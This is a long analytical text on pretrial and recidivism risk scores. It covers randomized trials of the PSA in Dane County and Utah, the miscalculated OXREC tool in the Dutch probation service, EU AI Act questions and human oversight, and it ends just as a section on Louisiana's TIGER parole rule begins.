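The same Kentucky law changed both arrest rules and bail recommendations, so researchers had to separate their effects. A randomized trial avoids that problem. Researchers based mainly at Harvard ran trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the pretrial score with nine published factors, in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in Utah. In both places, the courts calculated the score for every eligible case, but judges saw it in only a random half.

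### What hiding the score can reveal

In Dane County, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Other staff then calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Prosecutors could not see the numbers in advance, so they could not steer cases into either group. The printout gave the scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation, which the researchers reduced to two options: a signature bond, which releases people who promise in writing to return, or cash bail, which requires them to deposit money first.

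Here a false negative is a signature bond for someone who then has a new arrest, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. Because of the selective labels problem, nobody can count the false positives directly, but the trial can still measure how much the score changes their number. Scaled to 1,000 cases in each half, the early results were:

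| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 224 | 213 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 524 | 531 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |

Random assignment should give each half about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge gave signature bonds to seven more of these people when the score was visible, so must have given cash bail to seven fewer. There were also 11 fewer false negatives. Together, these changes amount to fewer than 20 mistakes avoided per 1,000 cases, which could easily be chance in a trial of this size.

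The method can show how the judge's total number of mistakes changes, but not what the total is. It could also understate the score's effect. The same judge decided the cases with and without printouts, and a judge who learned from the printouts to take missed court dates more seriously might do so in the other cases too. Imai and colleagues checked for influence between cases and found no sign of it, but a gradual change of habit would be hard to detect.

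### Dane County: the same number released

The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses use interim data on the first arrests of 1,891 people, about 40% of the cases enrolled. All of them came before one judge, who also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes told the judge about the person's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details of the arrest or criminal record.

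The judge gave 705 signature bonds with the score hidden and 705 with it shown, about 75% of cases in each group. Outcomes also hardly differed. With the score hidden, 29% of people missed court, 28% had a new arrest and 5% had a new violent arrest. With the score shown, the figures were 30%, 27% and 6%.

The totals were equal, but seeing the recommendation changed who got cash bail. When the recommendation was a signature bond, the judge chose one 85% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 89% of the time after seeing it. When the recommendation was cash bail, the judge's rate of choosing it rose from 43% to 52%. The score therefore made the judge more lenient with the first group and stricter with the second, and the two effects cancelled out.

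Some of the changes in decisions varied with the defendant's sex, which the PSA does not use. The share of women given signature bonds rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men given them fell from 74% to 72%. Imai and colleagues found signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women whatever their risk, and stricter with riskier men. They call this evidence suggestive, and the sample included only 400 women. They found no clear effect on racial differences.

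### The judge, the judge with the score, and the score alone

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same trial to compare three ways of deciding. Their measure is

expected cost = share of false negatives + ℓ × share of false positives

where both shares are out of all cases, and ℓ is how bad a needless cash bail order is compared with a release that leads to a new arrest. If ℓ is 1, the measure is simply the share of decisions that were wrong. Showing the judge the score made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error, overall or for any group they examined.

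Comparing the judge with the score alone is harder, since no court made decisions by the score alone. In the half of the trial where the judge didn't see the scores, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and the researchers know what those people did next. The judge also set cash bail for 89 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how they would have behaved with one. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated a range of possible results, from the most to the least favourable to the score. They narrowed the range using similar people from the other half of the trial.

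Following the score would clearly have produced more false positives than the judge's decisions did. The score recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while the judge required it for 25%. The two did not differ clearly in false negatives.

How much this counts against the score depends on ℓ. For new arrests, the judge is clearly better only if ℓ is at least 1.78, which means a needless cash bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed arrest. Under the threshold rule, a court that used a ratio of 1.78 would impose cash bail only on people whose risk is above 64%. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in a longer preprint with the same title, give the minimum ℓ as 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent arrests. The score alone was not clearly better at any ℓ from 0.01 to 100, so below these minimums the data do not show which is better.

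Many people would put ℓ below 1, since a new arrest may involve a victim and a defendant who can afford bail goes home. ℓ is 0.43 in the earlier monitoring example, where the harms are 3 and 7. A court that used the same value for cash bail could conclude that the judge does better than the score for violent arrests but not for the other two outcomes.

The result for violent arrests is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge may have beaten the score mostly by being more lenient, rather than by knowing better who was dangerous. Only about 5% of people had a violent arrest, so if both kinds of error count equally, whichever decision-maker orders less cash bail will make fewer mistakes. Setting no cash bail for anyone would probably have beaten both the judge and the score. In their first analysis, Imai and colleagues similarly found that a signature bond was best for the vast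 majority of people unless a bad outcome is considered far worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision.

James Greiner, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette in 2024 that the algorithm seemed to have been "set to be too harsh". He and his co-author Kosuke Imai argued that recalibration could fix this. The PSA doesn't give judges a probability to recalibrate, but Dane County could raise the threshold at which its local policy grid recommends cash bail. That would reduce the needless bail but might not make the advice much more useful, because in the first analysis cash bail was the best decision only slightly more often when it was recommended than when it wasn't.

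### When the judge should follow the score

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a simple rule, based on the three PSA scores, for when the judge should defer. They let the score replace the judge's decision only where this would reduce mistakes even under the least favourable assumption about unobserved behaviour. Under the best rule, the judge would defer to the PSA only for people with a violence flag and fairly high scores for missing court and new arrest. About 16% of people had the flag. On the least favourable assumption, the rule would improve the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points, so a court would lose little by ignoring it.

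This test is biased against lenient recommendations. When a judge sets cash bail against the score's advice, there is no record of how the person would have behaved on a signature bond, and the least favourable assumption is that they would have been arrested again. When a judge grants a signature bond against the score's advice, the outcome is on record. A score could therefore be right about everyone it recommended releasing and still fail the test for most of them. That burden of proof is reasonable for advice to detain people but hard to justify for advice to release them.

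The researchers also tried replacing the judge with Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024. They gave it the PSA's inputs and asked it to decide as a Dane County judge would. It ordered more needless cash bail than the judge did in every group they examined. Llama 3 is much weaker than current models, and it had no access to the police account or the hearing, so this is little evidence about what a current model would do with a full file.

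### Utah: judges who saw only a file

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, with 9,855 first-arrest cases in four Utah counties. Judges made the first bail decision without a hearing. They logged into an online system and read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they chose to look up. They also saw the PSA for the half of defendants assigned to it. The trial excluded people with some kinds of out-of-state record because the state's software could not calculate their scores.

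The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County but far more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. In the Utah cases where judges could not see the score, the PSA recommended release without cash bail 66% of the time. Judges set cash bail for about 80% of the people it recommended releasing, which was 52.7% of all cases. When judges could see the score, they set cash bail for about 72% of the people it recommended releasing, which was 46.1% of all cases. Overall, judges released 18% of people without cash bail when they could not see the score and 24% when they could.

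This extra leniency did not clearly lead to more arrests. The paper's figures imply that about 16% of people were arrested again within two years when the score was hidden and 17% when it was shown, a difference that chance could explain. Utah judges still rejected most of the score's release recommendations, so the trial can't show what would have happened if they had followed all of them.

Whether the score improved decisions depended on how the researchers valued the results. They set the harm of a new arrest after release at 1, and varied the harm of cash bail and the harm of a new arrest after cash bail between 0 and 1. They also varied a penalty for "regret", which applies when a different decision would have led to no arrest. The more harm they assigned to cash bail, the wider the range of other values at which showing the score was better, as expected given that judges who saw it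 set less bail. A small penalty for regret also favoured showing the score. Larger penalties favoured it less, because the penalty also applied to releasing people whose arrests bail would have prevented.

### Risk is different from the benefit of intervening

The PSA predicts what a person will do if released. A judge considering cash bail also needs to know whether bail would change that. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types. "Safe" people would have no new arrest with or without cash bail. "Preventable" cases would have one only if released without bail. "Backlash" cases would have one only with cash bail, perhaps because they lost a job while in jail or ran short of money after paying. The last type would have a new arrest whatever the judge did.

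Suppose two groups of 100 people have the same risk score:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 65 | 60 |
| Preventable | 25 | 5 |
| Backlash | 5 | 10 |
| New arrest either way | 5 | 25 |
| People with a new arrest if all are released | 30 | 30 |
| People with a new arrest if all get cash bail | 10 | 35 |

Suppose a perfectly calibrated risk score gives everyone in two groups of 100 people a 30% chance of a new arrest if released without bail. Bail prevents 20 arrests in group A and adds five in group B. If bail does 1 unit of harm to each person and a new arrest does 7, releasing either group without bail results in 210 units of harm. With bail, the total is 170 units in group A (100 + 10 × 7) and 345 in group B (100 + 35 × 7). With these values, bail is worthwhile only if it lowers a person's chance of a new arrest by at least about 14 percentage points (1/7), and the risk score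 doesn't measure that reduction.

Accounting for regret can change the answer again. In each group, 70 people would have had no new arrest if released. If needless bail does each of them 1 more unit of harm, the total harm from bail in group A rises to 240 units, and release becomes the better choice.

A "triage score" would estimate what happens under each available decision, not only under release. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without bail, so nobody can sort individuals into the four types. Imai and colleagues avoid having to sort them by adding up the losses from each outcome separately. The example does the same, using only the two totals and not the number of preventable cases.

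Estimating those totals still requires comparing similar people who got different decisions. If judges set bail because people seemed dangerous in ways the researchers can't see, the comparison will be wrong. Utah is a good place to try this because the researchers had the judges' files, including the officers' accounts, which they analysed with a language model. They could not have done the same in Dane County, where the judge also heard from lawyers. Even in Utah, a judge's own records search might have turned up something that isn't in the data.

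*Triage Score* provides a way to evaluate decisions, not a score that a court could use. The paper acknowledges that when a judge has only two options, ordinary costs can express anything that regret does. The framework adds more when there are several options, such as release, low bail, high bail and detention. But each option needs its own prediction, based on the people who received it, and some options are rare.

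The argument matters for disputed base rates because recalibration corrects only one of the predictions a judge needs. A county could establish beyond doubt that 30% of released people with a given score are arrested again, and still not know whether it was dealing with group A or group B. The first Dane County analysis estimated that 33% of people would miss court on a signature bond and 20% would miss it even with high bail. Those estimates depend on strong assumptions, including that bail never makes anyone more likely to miss court, but they imply that bail would make no difference for most of the people an accurate score would identify as risky.

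### Scores that help to cause what they predict

A restriction can also make a wrong prediction look right. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) imagine Terrell, an 18-year-old with no record whom a tool rates high risk after a drug arrest. Because of the score, the judge rules out probation and sentences him to five years in prison. A cellmate extorts money from him, he joins a gang for protection, and soon after his release he kills a man who owes the gang money. Anyone checking the tool's record would count this as a correct prediction, but prison led to the killing, which makes Terrell a backlash case in the terms of *Triage Score*.

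This requires that the score affect the sentence and that prison make some people more likely to reoffend. For the first, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite *Loomis*, pointing out that the judge never said what he would have done if the score had been low. For the second, they cite studies in which people who went to prison reoffended more than similar people who did not, and others that found similar effects from short pretrial detention.

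Past decisions can also make an irrelevant fact predictive. In their example, everyone has a 30% chance of reoffending after probation and 45% after prison, whatever their hair colour, but judges imprison 80% of blue-haired defendants and 20% of others. As a result, 42% of blue-haired defendants reoffend, compared with 33% of the rest. A developer who ignores sentences will find that blue hair predicts crime, and validation on similar data will confirm it. If courts then imprison people because of that score, the pattern will continue. The difference would disappear if the developer compared people who received the same sentence.

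Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want tools to predict each person's behaviour under each possible sentence, which is close to what a triage score would do. If the predicted risk of reoffending is about the same for prison and probation, a judge can be more confident that it reflects the person. If it is much higher for prison, a high score may be a reason to choose probation. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen know of no tool that does this. The developers of a British reconviction score that strongly influenced COMPAS openly acknowledged that it did not account for the effect of the sentence.

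Requiring such predictions could make tools too expensive to develop, and some self-fulfilling scores do good, as when a low score keeps someone out of a prison that would have made them more likely to reoffend. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that they want these effects to be understood but don't propose banning tools in the meantime. They add that a judge's private hunch can also be self-fulfilling and is harder to examine.

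They present Terrell as proof that this could happen, but do not estimate how often it does. The Dane County trial suggests the effect is sometimes small, because a score that barely changes who gets bail can't cause much crime through bail. The PSA is also less exposed to this effect than a sentencing tool, since its developers used data only on people whom courts had released. The danger is greater where a score decides the outcome, or where judges respond to high scores with long sentences.

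### Why other studies favour algorithms

The Dane County result doesn't necessarily contradict the bail studies in New York and the mid-Atlantic city, where algorithms chose better than most judges. Those studies compared algorithms and judges at the same release rate, which tests only how well each ranks people. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the PSA's actual recommendations, which would have imposed cash bail on many more people. The PSA could have ranked people as well as the judge and still done worse because of where the county set the cutoff for recommending cash bail.

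The algorithms and outcomes also differed. Dane County used a national score, and the other two algorithms were local. The New York study mainly counted missed court dates, while the main Dane County results concern new arrests.

The Dane County trial also had only one judge. About 10% of the 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city beat the algorithm, and the Dane County judge may also be one of the few who do.

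Finally, the judges had different information. Those in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a written report, while the Dane County judge sometimes heard about a person's work and family from a lawyer. The best reason to override a score is a fact it leaves out. A Utah judge reading an officer's two paragraphs has few such facts, and so has more reason to defer to the PSA than the Dane County judge does, particularly when the recommendation is release.

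## OXREC in the Netherlands: a score miscalculated since 2018

The researchers in Dane County and Utah could assume that the courts had calculated the score correctly, but Dutch probation officers spent seven years using a tool that never gave the probability its developers intended. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, which the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published in February 2026, explains what went wrong.

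OXREC, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates a person's percentage chance of reoffending within one or two years, both for any offence and for violence. The three Dutch probation organisations advise prosecutors, judges and prisons about suspects and convicted people, for example on whether to require treatment or ban someone from an area. For each person, an officer answers 13 questions on topics such as age, past violence, work, income and drug use, which OXREC uses to calculate the risk. For any offence, a two-year risk below 30% counts as low and 50% or more as high. For violence, the cut-offs are 10% and 30%.

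### From Swedish prisoners to Dutch suspects

Researchers at Oxford University built OXREC from the records of 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Before adopting it, the Dutch probation service asked them to test it on Dutch data. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for 9,072 released prisoners and 6,329 non-prisoners, using records from 2011 and 2012. The AUC for violent reoffending was 0.68, which is ordinary for a tool of this kind but lower than the AUC of about 0.75 in Sweden.

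The base rates differed more. Within two years, 59% of the Swedish prisoners had reoffended, compared with 44% of the Dutch prisoners and 28% of the Dutch non-prisoners. OXREC therefore predicted far too many reoffenders, and the developers recalibrated it separately for the two Dutch groups. The formula is

risk = 1 − S^exp(k × T)

Here T is the total of a person's weights, S is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend, and k stretches or shrinks the differences between people. For any reoffending within two years, S is 0.2857 in Sweden, 0.4450 for Dutch prisoners and 0.5612 for Dutch non-prisoners. The values of k are 1, 0.8604 and 0.7741. This gives the following risks:

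| Total of weights (T) | Swedish formula | Dutch prisoners | Dutch non-prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 37% | 29% | 23% |
| 0 | 71% | 56% | 44% |
| 1 | 97% | 85% | 71% |

The Inspectorate describes this as lowering everyone's risk in the same way, which is roughly right, but the drop depends on the total. Risk falls by 8 points for a Dutch prisoner with a total of −1 and by 16 for one with a total of zero. Recalibration could not restore the lost AUC.

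The developers did not refit the weights, so drug use, for example, still counts for as much relative to the other factors as it did among Swedish prisoners. Suppose 300 of 1,000 Dutch prisoners use drugs, and the recalibrated score predicts 180 reoffenders among them and 260 among the other 700. If the real numbers are 150 and 290, the predicted total of 440 is right, but the score overstates drug users' risk by an average of 10 percentage points.

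Fazel, Wolf and colleagues thought new weights were unnecessary because, after recalibration, the predicted number of reoffenders matched the observed number. As the example shows, these totals can match even when the predictions are wrong for particular kinds of people. The researchers also compared predictions with outcomes across the range of risk, which is a better test, and acknowledged that a country where the factors work very differently would need a new model. The weights seem to work reasonably well in other countries. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, found an AUC of 0.71.

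The Dutch service defines 11 of the 13 factors differently from the Swedish data. For example, it counts volunteering and looking after one's children as having a job, which in Sweden meant only paid work. Officers also use OXREC for suspects who have not been convicted, a group missing from both the Swedish and the Dutch data.

### Two missing factors

The original OXREC also included migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The service left out migration background because treating people differently by ethnicity would breach the Dutch constitution. The developers had no Dutch data on severe mental illness.

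Leaving a factor out properly means refitting the weights of all the others, because each weight depends on which other factors are in the model. The developers instead gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. This is a common way to fill a gap when estimating a whole group's risk, and adding the same constant for everyone doesn't change anyone's rank.

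Averaging the weight introduces a small error for individuals. The published weight is negative, so a migration background slightly lowered a person's estimated risk in the Swedish model. For a Dutch prisoner whose other weights total zero, the full weight would give a 52% risk of any reoffending, while the averaged weight gives 54%. The averaging was meant to prevent discrimination, but it made the estimates for people with a migration background slightly higher than under the Swedish model. Nobody knows whether the Swedish weight was right for the Netherlands.

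OXREC scores everyone as if they had no severe mental illness, and officers have no way to enter one. Because severe mental illness raised risk in the Swedish data, the tool underestimates the risk of people who have it. An officer who knows that a man has psychosis therefore has a good reason to depart from the score, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. But the officer also has to know that OXREC leaves out the illness, and the Inspectorate found that the service did not explain the tool well enough for officers to recognise when it was less reliable.

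### What the software did

The service then built the formulas into its own software, with three faults that were there from the start in 2018:

- It used the prisoners' formula for non-prisoners and the non-prisoners' formula for prisoners.
- It treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners. Because of the first fault, they got the prisoners' formula after all, which was the right one.
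- For general reoffending, it gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The first fault matters most. A non-prisoner with a total of zero should have got a risk of 44% (medium) but got 56% (high). A long-term prisoner with the same total got 44% instead of 56%. The wrong drug weight would lower the same prisoner's risk by only about 2 percentage points.

In effect, the software gave each group the other group's base rate. Comparing predicted and actual reoffending would have revealed this, but the service never repeated the validation after 2018. Testing the AUC within each group would not have revealed it. Unlike the Canadian prison service in *Ewert*, the Dutch service had commissioned local research, but that research tested the published formula, not the software officers used.

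OXREC's formula was public, unlike the COMPAS formula in *Loomis*, so secrecy was not the problem either. Probation reports gave the percentage, and the Inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mentioned an OXREC result. A defence lawyer who knew the officer's answers could have recalculated the score by hand, but apparently none did.

### What the 21% figure measures

To estimate the damage, the Inspectorate calculated OXREC's results with and without the faults, including the two missing factors:

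| Risk category | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

About 21% of the categories for any reoffending were wrong, meaning they differed from what the developers intended, and two thirds of those were too low. The simulation did not compare either version of the score with whether people reoffended.

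The 21% comes from a simulation that, according to the Inspectorate's appendix, ran through every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in total. The appendix describes no weighting by how often each combination occurs, so one that fits nobody apparently counted as much as one that fits thousands of people a year. Newspapers and politicians nevertheless treated the 21% as a share of real cases. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time".

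This could change the conclusion about which errors were more common. Three of OXREC's four categories for time in prison are six months or longer, so long-term prisoners, whose risk the swap understated, probably make up a large part of the simulation. In the developers' Dutch data, they were only about 13% of people, while non-prisoners, whose risk the swap overstated, were 41%. Most of the rest were short-term prisoners, who got the right formula by accident. Severe mental illness may distort the result in the same direction. If the simulation treated it as a yes-or-no answer like the others, half of the combinations included it, whereas only 3% of Swedish prisoners had it.

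If the service's recent cases resemble the developers' data, the most serious fault caused the software to score about three times as many people too high as too low. The developers also found that very few non-prisoners should score above 50% for any reoffending, so many of the non-prisoners whom the software rated high probably belonged in the medium category.

Public concern was mostly about risk scores that were too low. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), a member of the Dutch lower house asked how many serious violent offenders had been released early because of the errors. A victims' organisation, quoted in ANP's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering*, worried about early leave and light supervision. Those worries are reasonable for long-term prisoners. But suspects and people on probation may have faced stricter conditions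 than they should have, and the simulation can't show which group was larger. Running the correct formula on the answers officers actually entered would give a much better estimate.

### Officers and the score

Officers used OXREC about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and their final risk rating matched OXREC's category in 78% of cases. They had to complete it for every person they advised on and give reasons for departing from its result. The software inserted the result into the report and then immediately asked for the officer's own rating.

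Officers learned in training that the tool supports their judgement and does not replace it, but a training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. Research on human prediction doesn't support that claim. Even the untrained people in Dressel and Farid's experiment did better than chance, and OXREC's own AUC of 0.68 is not very far above a coin's 0.5. In another passage, a speaker suggested that an officer who thought the risk was medium when OXREC rated it low could check whether the percentage was a point or two from the boundary and adjust their judgement accordingly. But the faults moved the estimates for any reoffending by about 5 points on average, so a difference of a point or two was not meaningful.

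The Inspectorate saw a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Of the five officers it interviewed, some said that OXREC counted as much as their own assessment, saved them some thinking and could settle doubtful cases. Others said that they still had to justify the whole rating and could depart from the tool. An earlier study by VU University Amsterdam found that OXREC and the person's offending history had the most influence on officers' ratings of general risk, though OXREC was not decisive. For violence, OXREC was the most influential factor.

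The 78% agreement rate is weak evidence of automation bias. Officers and OXREC use much of the same information, so they should often agree even if no officer looks at the score. Some agreement would also occur by chance. If an officer and the tool independently rated 40% of people low, 40% medium and 20% high, they would still agree 36% of the time. The figure also doesn't show whether the other 22% of ratings were more accurate than the score.

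Experiments suggest that automation bias is not universal. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert, though they could still have followed both too readily. In the COMPAS anchoring experiment, people's risk ratings changed substantially with the scores they saw, but judges in Kentucky and Utah regularly rejected recommendations to release people. How far people defer seems to depend on what the advice is and who will get the blame, so results from one setting may not apply to Dutch probation officers.

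The probation service could still test whether the faults changed officers' advice. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's response to the report, says nobody can establish this because nobody can reconstruct a human judgement afterwards. That is true of a single case, but across thousands of cases a researcher could compare non-prisoners whom the faulty software put at 49% with those it put at 51%. The two groups should be nearly identical, and the correct formula would put almost all of both below 50%. If officers rated many more of the second group as high risk, the wrong label must have influenced them.

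### Neighbourhood and income

A separate dispute concerns two of the 13 factors. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that OXREC's neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec* describes the concern as unequal treatment by race or social class.

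The minister at the time replied that the neighbourhood score selects people by socio-economic status and not by ethnicity. This doesn't answer the objection, since a factor that measures socio-economic status can still correlate with ethnicity. The minister added, in the reply reproduced in Privacy-Web's *antwoord op vragen over twijfels bij het gebruik van een bepaald risicotaxatie*, that OXREC predicts no worse than other tools. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether OXREC needs these two factors.

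The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. Its guidelines allow an agency to use such a factor only if, among other things, the factor substantially improves the tool, no reasonable alternative exists and the benefits outweigh the harm. The service had not tested OXREC without the two factors, so the Inspectorate concluded that the current use was unlawful discrimination.

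The service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changes a person's probability by only 0 to 2 points on average. This also weakened the service's own case, because if the effect is that small, OXREC would lose little without the score. The effect of income is unknown.

The general argument for keeping the two factors is reasonable. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the state secretary for justice agreed that ignoring factors linked to reoffending could make estimates less realistic, and said that the service would remove a factor only if it led to unjustified discrimination. The probation director Jessica Westerik told Dutch television that there had been enough scientific evidence to treat both factors as relevant. But a relevant factor can still add almost nothing once the tool knows a person's record, age and drug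 use. Refitting OXREC with and without each factor would settle this by showing how the accuracy differs and whose risk category changes. Deleting the two factors without refitting would repeat the mistake the developers made with migration background.

### The defence and the suspension

The service argues that a professional with a tool judges better than a professional alone. It calls OXREC a "mirror" in which officers check an opinion they have already formed. It also points out that officers rarely learn whether the people they assessed went on to reoffend, so the tool gives them feedback they would otherwise lack. Lin and colleagues' experiment supports the idea that people predict better with feedback. But a tool with the wrong base rate gives misleading feedback, and officers who learned from OXREC may have learned to overestimate the risk that non-prisoners will reoffend.

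OXREC's developers, Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe (2022), criticise other tools in *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment for People in the Criminal Justice* for secret scoring, outdated evidence and high costs, and present OXREC as a way to address such problems. The worst errors came from the service's software, and little in the Inspectorate's report contradicts the developers about the tool itself. The Inspectorate states that it did not judge the scientific quality of the algorithms.

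The Inspectorate warned the service in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and suspended OXREC on 12 February 2026. At the usual rate, officers would have used it about 25,000 times between the warning and the suspension. The state secretary told parliament that suspending it earlier would not have been responsible, because officers first needed new working arrangements. Officers now rate risk without OXREC, with safeguards such as having a second officer check the advice.

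The service had already repaired the worst known fault by the time of the suspension. Research on human prediction suggests that a corrected OXREC would probably rank people better than officers working alone. But the service had not yet verified the rest of the software, and after seven years of unnoticed errors it had little reason to assume that nothing else was wrong. A short suspension was therefore sensible, but a long one is harder to justify because nobody is measuring how accurate the officers are without the tool.

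The service kept using the STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007 for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The Inspectorate found no errors in how the software calculated these tools, but the evidence behind them is in some ways thinner than for OXREC. Nobody appears to have validated the STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007 in the Netherlands, and the Dutch study of the STATIC-99R used data from 1995 to 2002 and did not test calibration. Officers see only a category for these tools, not a probability. "High" on the STATIC-99R starts at a 19.6% risk, which would be low on OXREC's scale for any reoffending, so an officer who uses both could easily misread one of them.

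The government wants to bring OXREC back once the service has made all the improvements, and promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. The service is repeating the Dutch validation, according to the Algorithm Register's official entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, which was last changed four days after the suspension and lists the tool as "in development".

The new validation will need new base rates. EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (July 2026) puts two-year reoffending at nearly half for former prisoners and about 34% after community service or probation supervision. The rates in the developers' data were 44% and 28%. The groups may not be identical, but if they are comparable, even a correctly programmed OXREC would now somewhat underestimate reoffending. The lack of a base rate for suspects is a bigger gap.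 According to 1848.nl's *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (2026), the latest official figures cover people after a conviction, after prison, and after community service or supervision, but not people still awaiting a verdict.

### European law and the officer's role

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. OXREC is not banned, because an officer makes the final assessment and also considers other information, though the Inspectorate thinks that it appears at first sight to fall under the ban since it predicts crime from personal characteristics. OXREC is instead a "high-risk" system, which is legal but subject to strict requirements on data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

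The service disagreed, arguing that OXREC is not AI because it does not keep learning. The Act doesn't require continued learning. It covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and the Inspectorate counts OXREC as AI because its weights were derived from data using a statistical method. The Inspectorate excludes the three tools for sexual offences because people devised their scoring rules. This distinction is odd, since a wrong "high" rating does the same damage whether people set the points themselves or used a regression.

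The Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and decide not to follow its output. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses like this one until as late as December 2027. Public authorities have longer for systems already in use, and the Inspectorate gives OXREC's deadline as 2 August 2030. The duties can apply sooner if a system is significantly redesigned, so refitting OXREC's weights might bring that deadline forward. The duty to train staff to use AI responsibly already applies.

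The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question under data protection law in 2023. SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. In that case, a low score almost always led the bank to refuse credit. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise companies could avoid the rules by dividing the work between them. EU law allows such decisions only in limited circumstances and with safeguards, such as a right to contest them.

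OXREC is further from the final decision. An officer considers the score, and a judge then considers the officer's advice along with the rest of the case. A spokesperson for the Dutch judiciary's council told ANP that judges don't rely on the advice alone. The ruling also concerned a contract, not a criminal case. It would be easier to apply if officers nearly always adopted the score and judges nearly always adopted the advice. For violence, where OXREC influenced officers most, it is at least plausible that officers nearly always adopt the score, though the agreement rate can't establish it. Nobody has measured how often judges adopt the advice.

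### Whether human oversight protects anyone

Under both laws, a tool's legal status depends on what the human adds. Ben Green, who with Yiling Chen tested how people respond to risk scores, argued in 2022 that this is a mistake. He said people mostly can't do what oversight rules require, because they are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the rules make flawed tools look acceptable, since an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human in charge. He would require agencies to show in advance that a tool is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, then submit the plan to democratic review.

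The OXREC case supports much of this. Officers could disagree with the tool and did so in 22% of cases, but in seven years their oversight did not reveal its faults. When the faults became public, the Ministry repeated the service's assurance that the tool was not decisive. It also said that nobody could trace the consequences because human judgement was involved. The officers' involvement helped keep the tool legal and later made it harder to establish whether the tool had harmed anyone.

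A defender of human oversight could reply that the service never gave officers a fair chance to exercise it. They could not see the weights, received little explanation of the tool and heard that their own judgement was no better than a coin toss. Some of their departures from the score may also have corrected a wrong category, even if they did not know why it was wrong.

Better training would help with some errors but not with the swapped formulas. An officer who sees a non-prisoner rated at 56% instead of 44% cannot notice the mistake, because both figures are believable and a single person's outcome is consistent with either. The error shows only in the totals, when far fewer than 56% of the people given that score reoffend. Finding it takes someone with access to the software and the outcomes of thousands of cases. The Inspectorate found the faults by reading the code, which is the kind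 of institutional check that Green prefers to relying on individual officers.

His proposal would have needed to go beyond the usual evidence, though, because OXREC had a large national validation before anyone used it, and an agency could have presented that study as proof of the tool's suitability. Running a few hundred known cases through the finished software would have been cheaper and would have exposed the swap immediately.

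None of this justifies making the score binding. OXREC is calculated as if no one has untreated psychosis, so an officer who meets a man with the condition can take it into account only if the officer is free to depart from the score.

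## TIGER in Louisiana: a score that decides parole eligibility

Since 2024, Louisiana law has forbidden the state's parole board to parole anyone whose risk rating is above "low", whatever its members know about the person. ProPublica and the local newsroom Verite News investigated the rule in 2025. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population from parole.

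### A treatment tool with a new purpose

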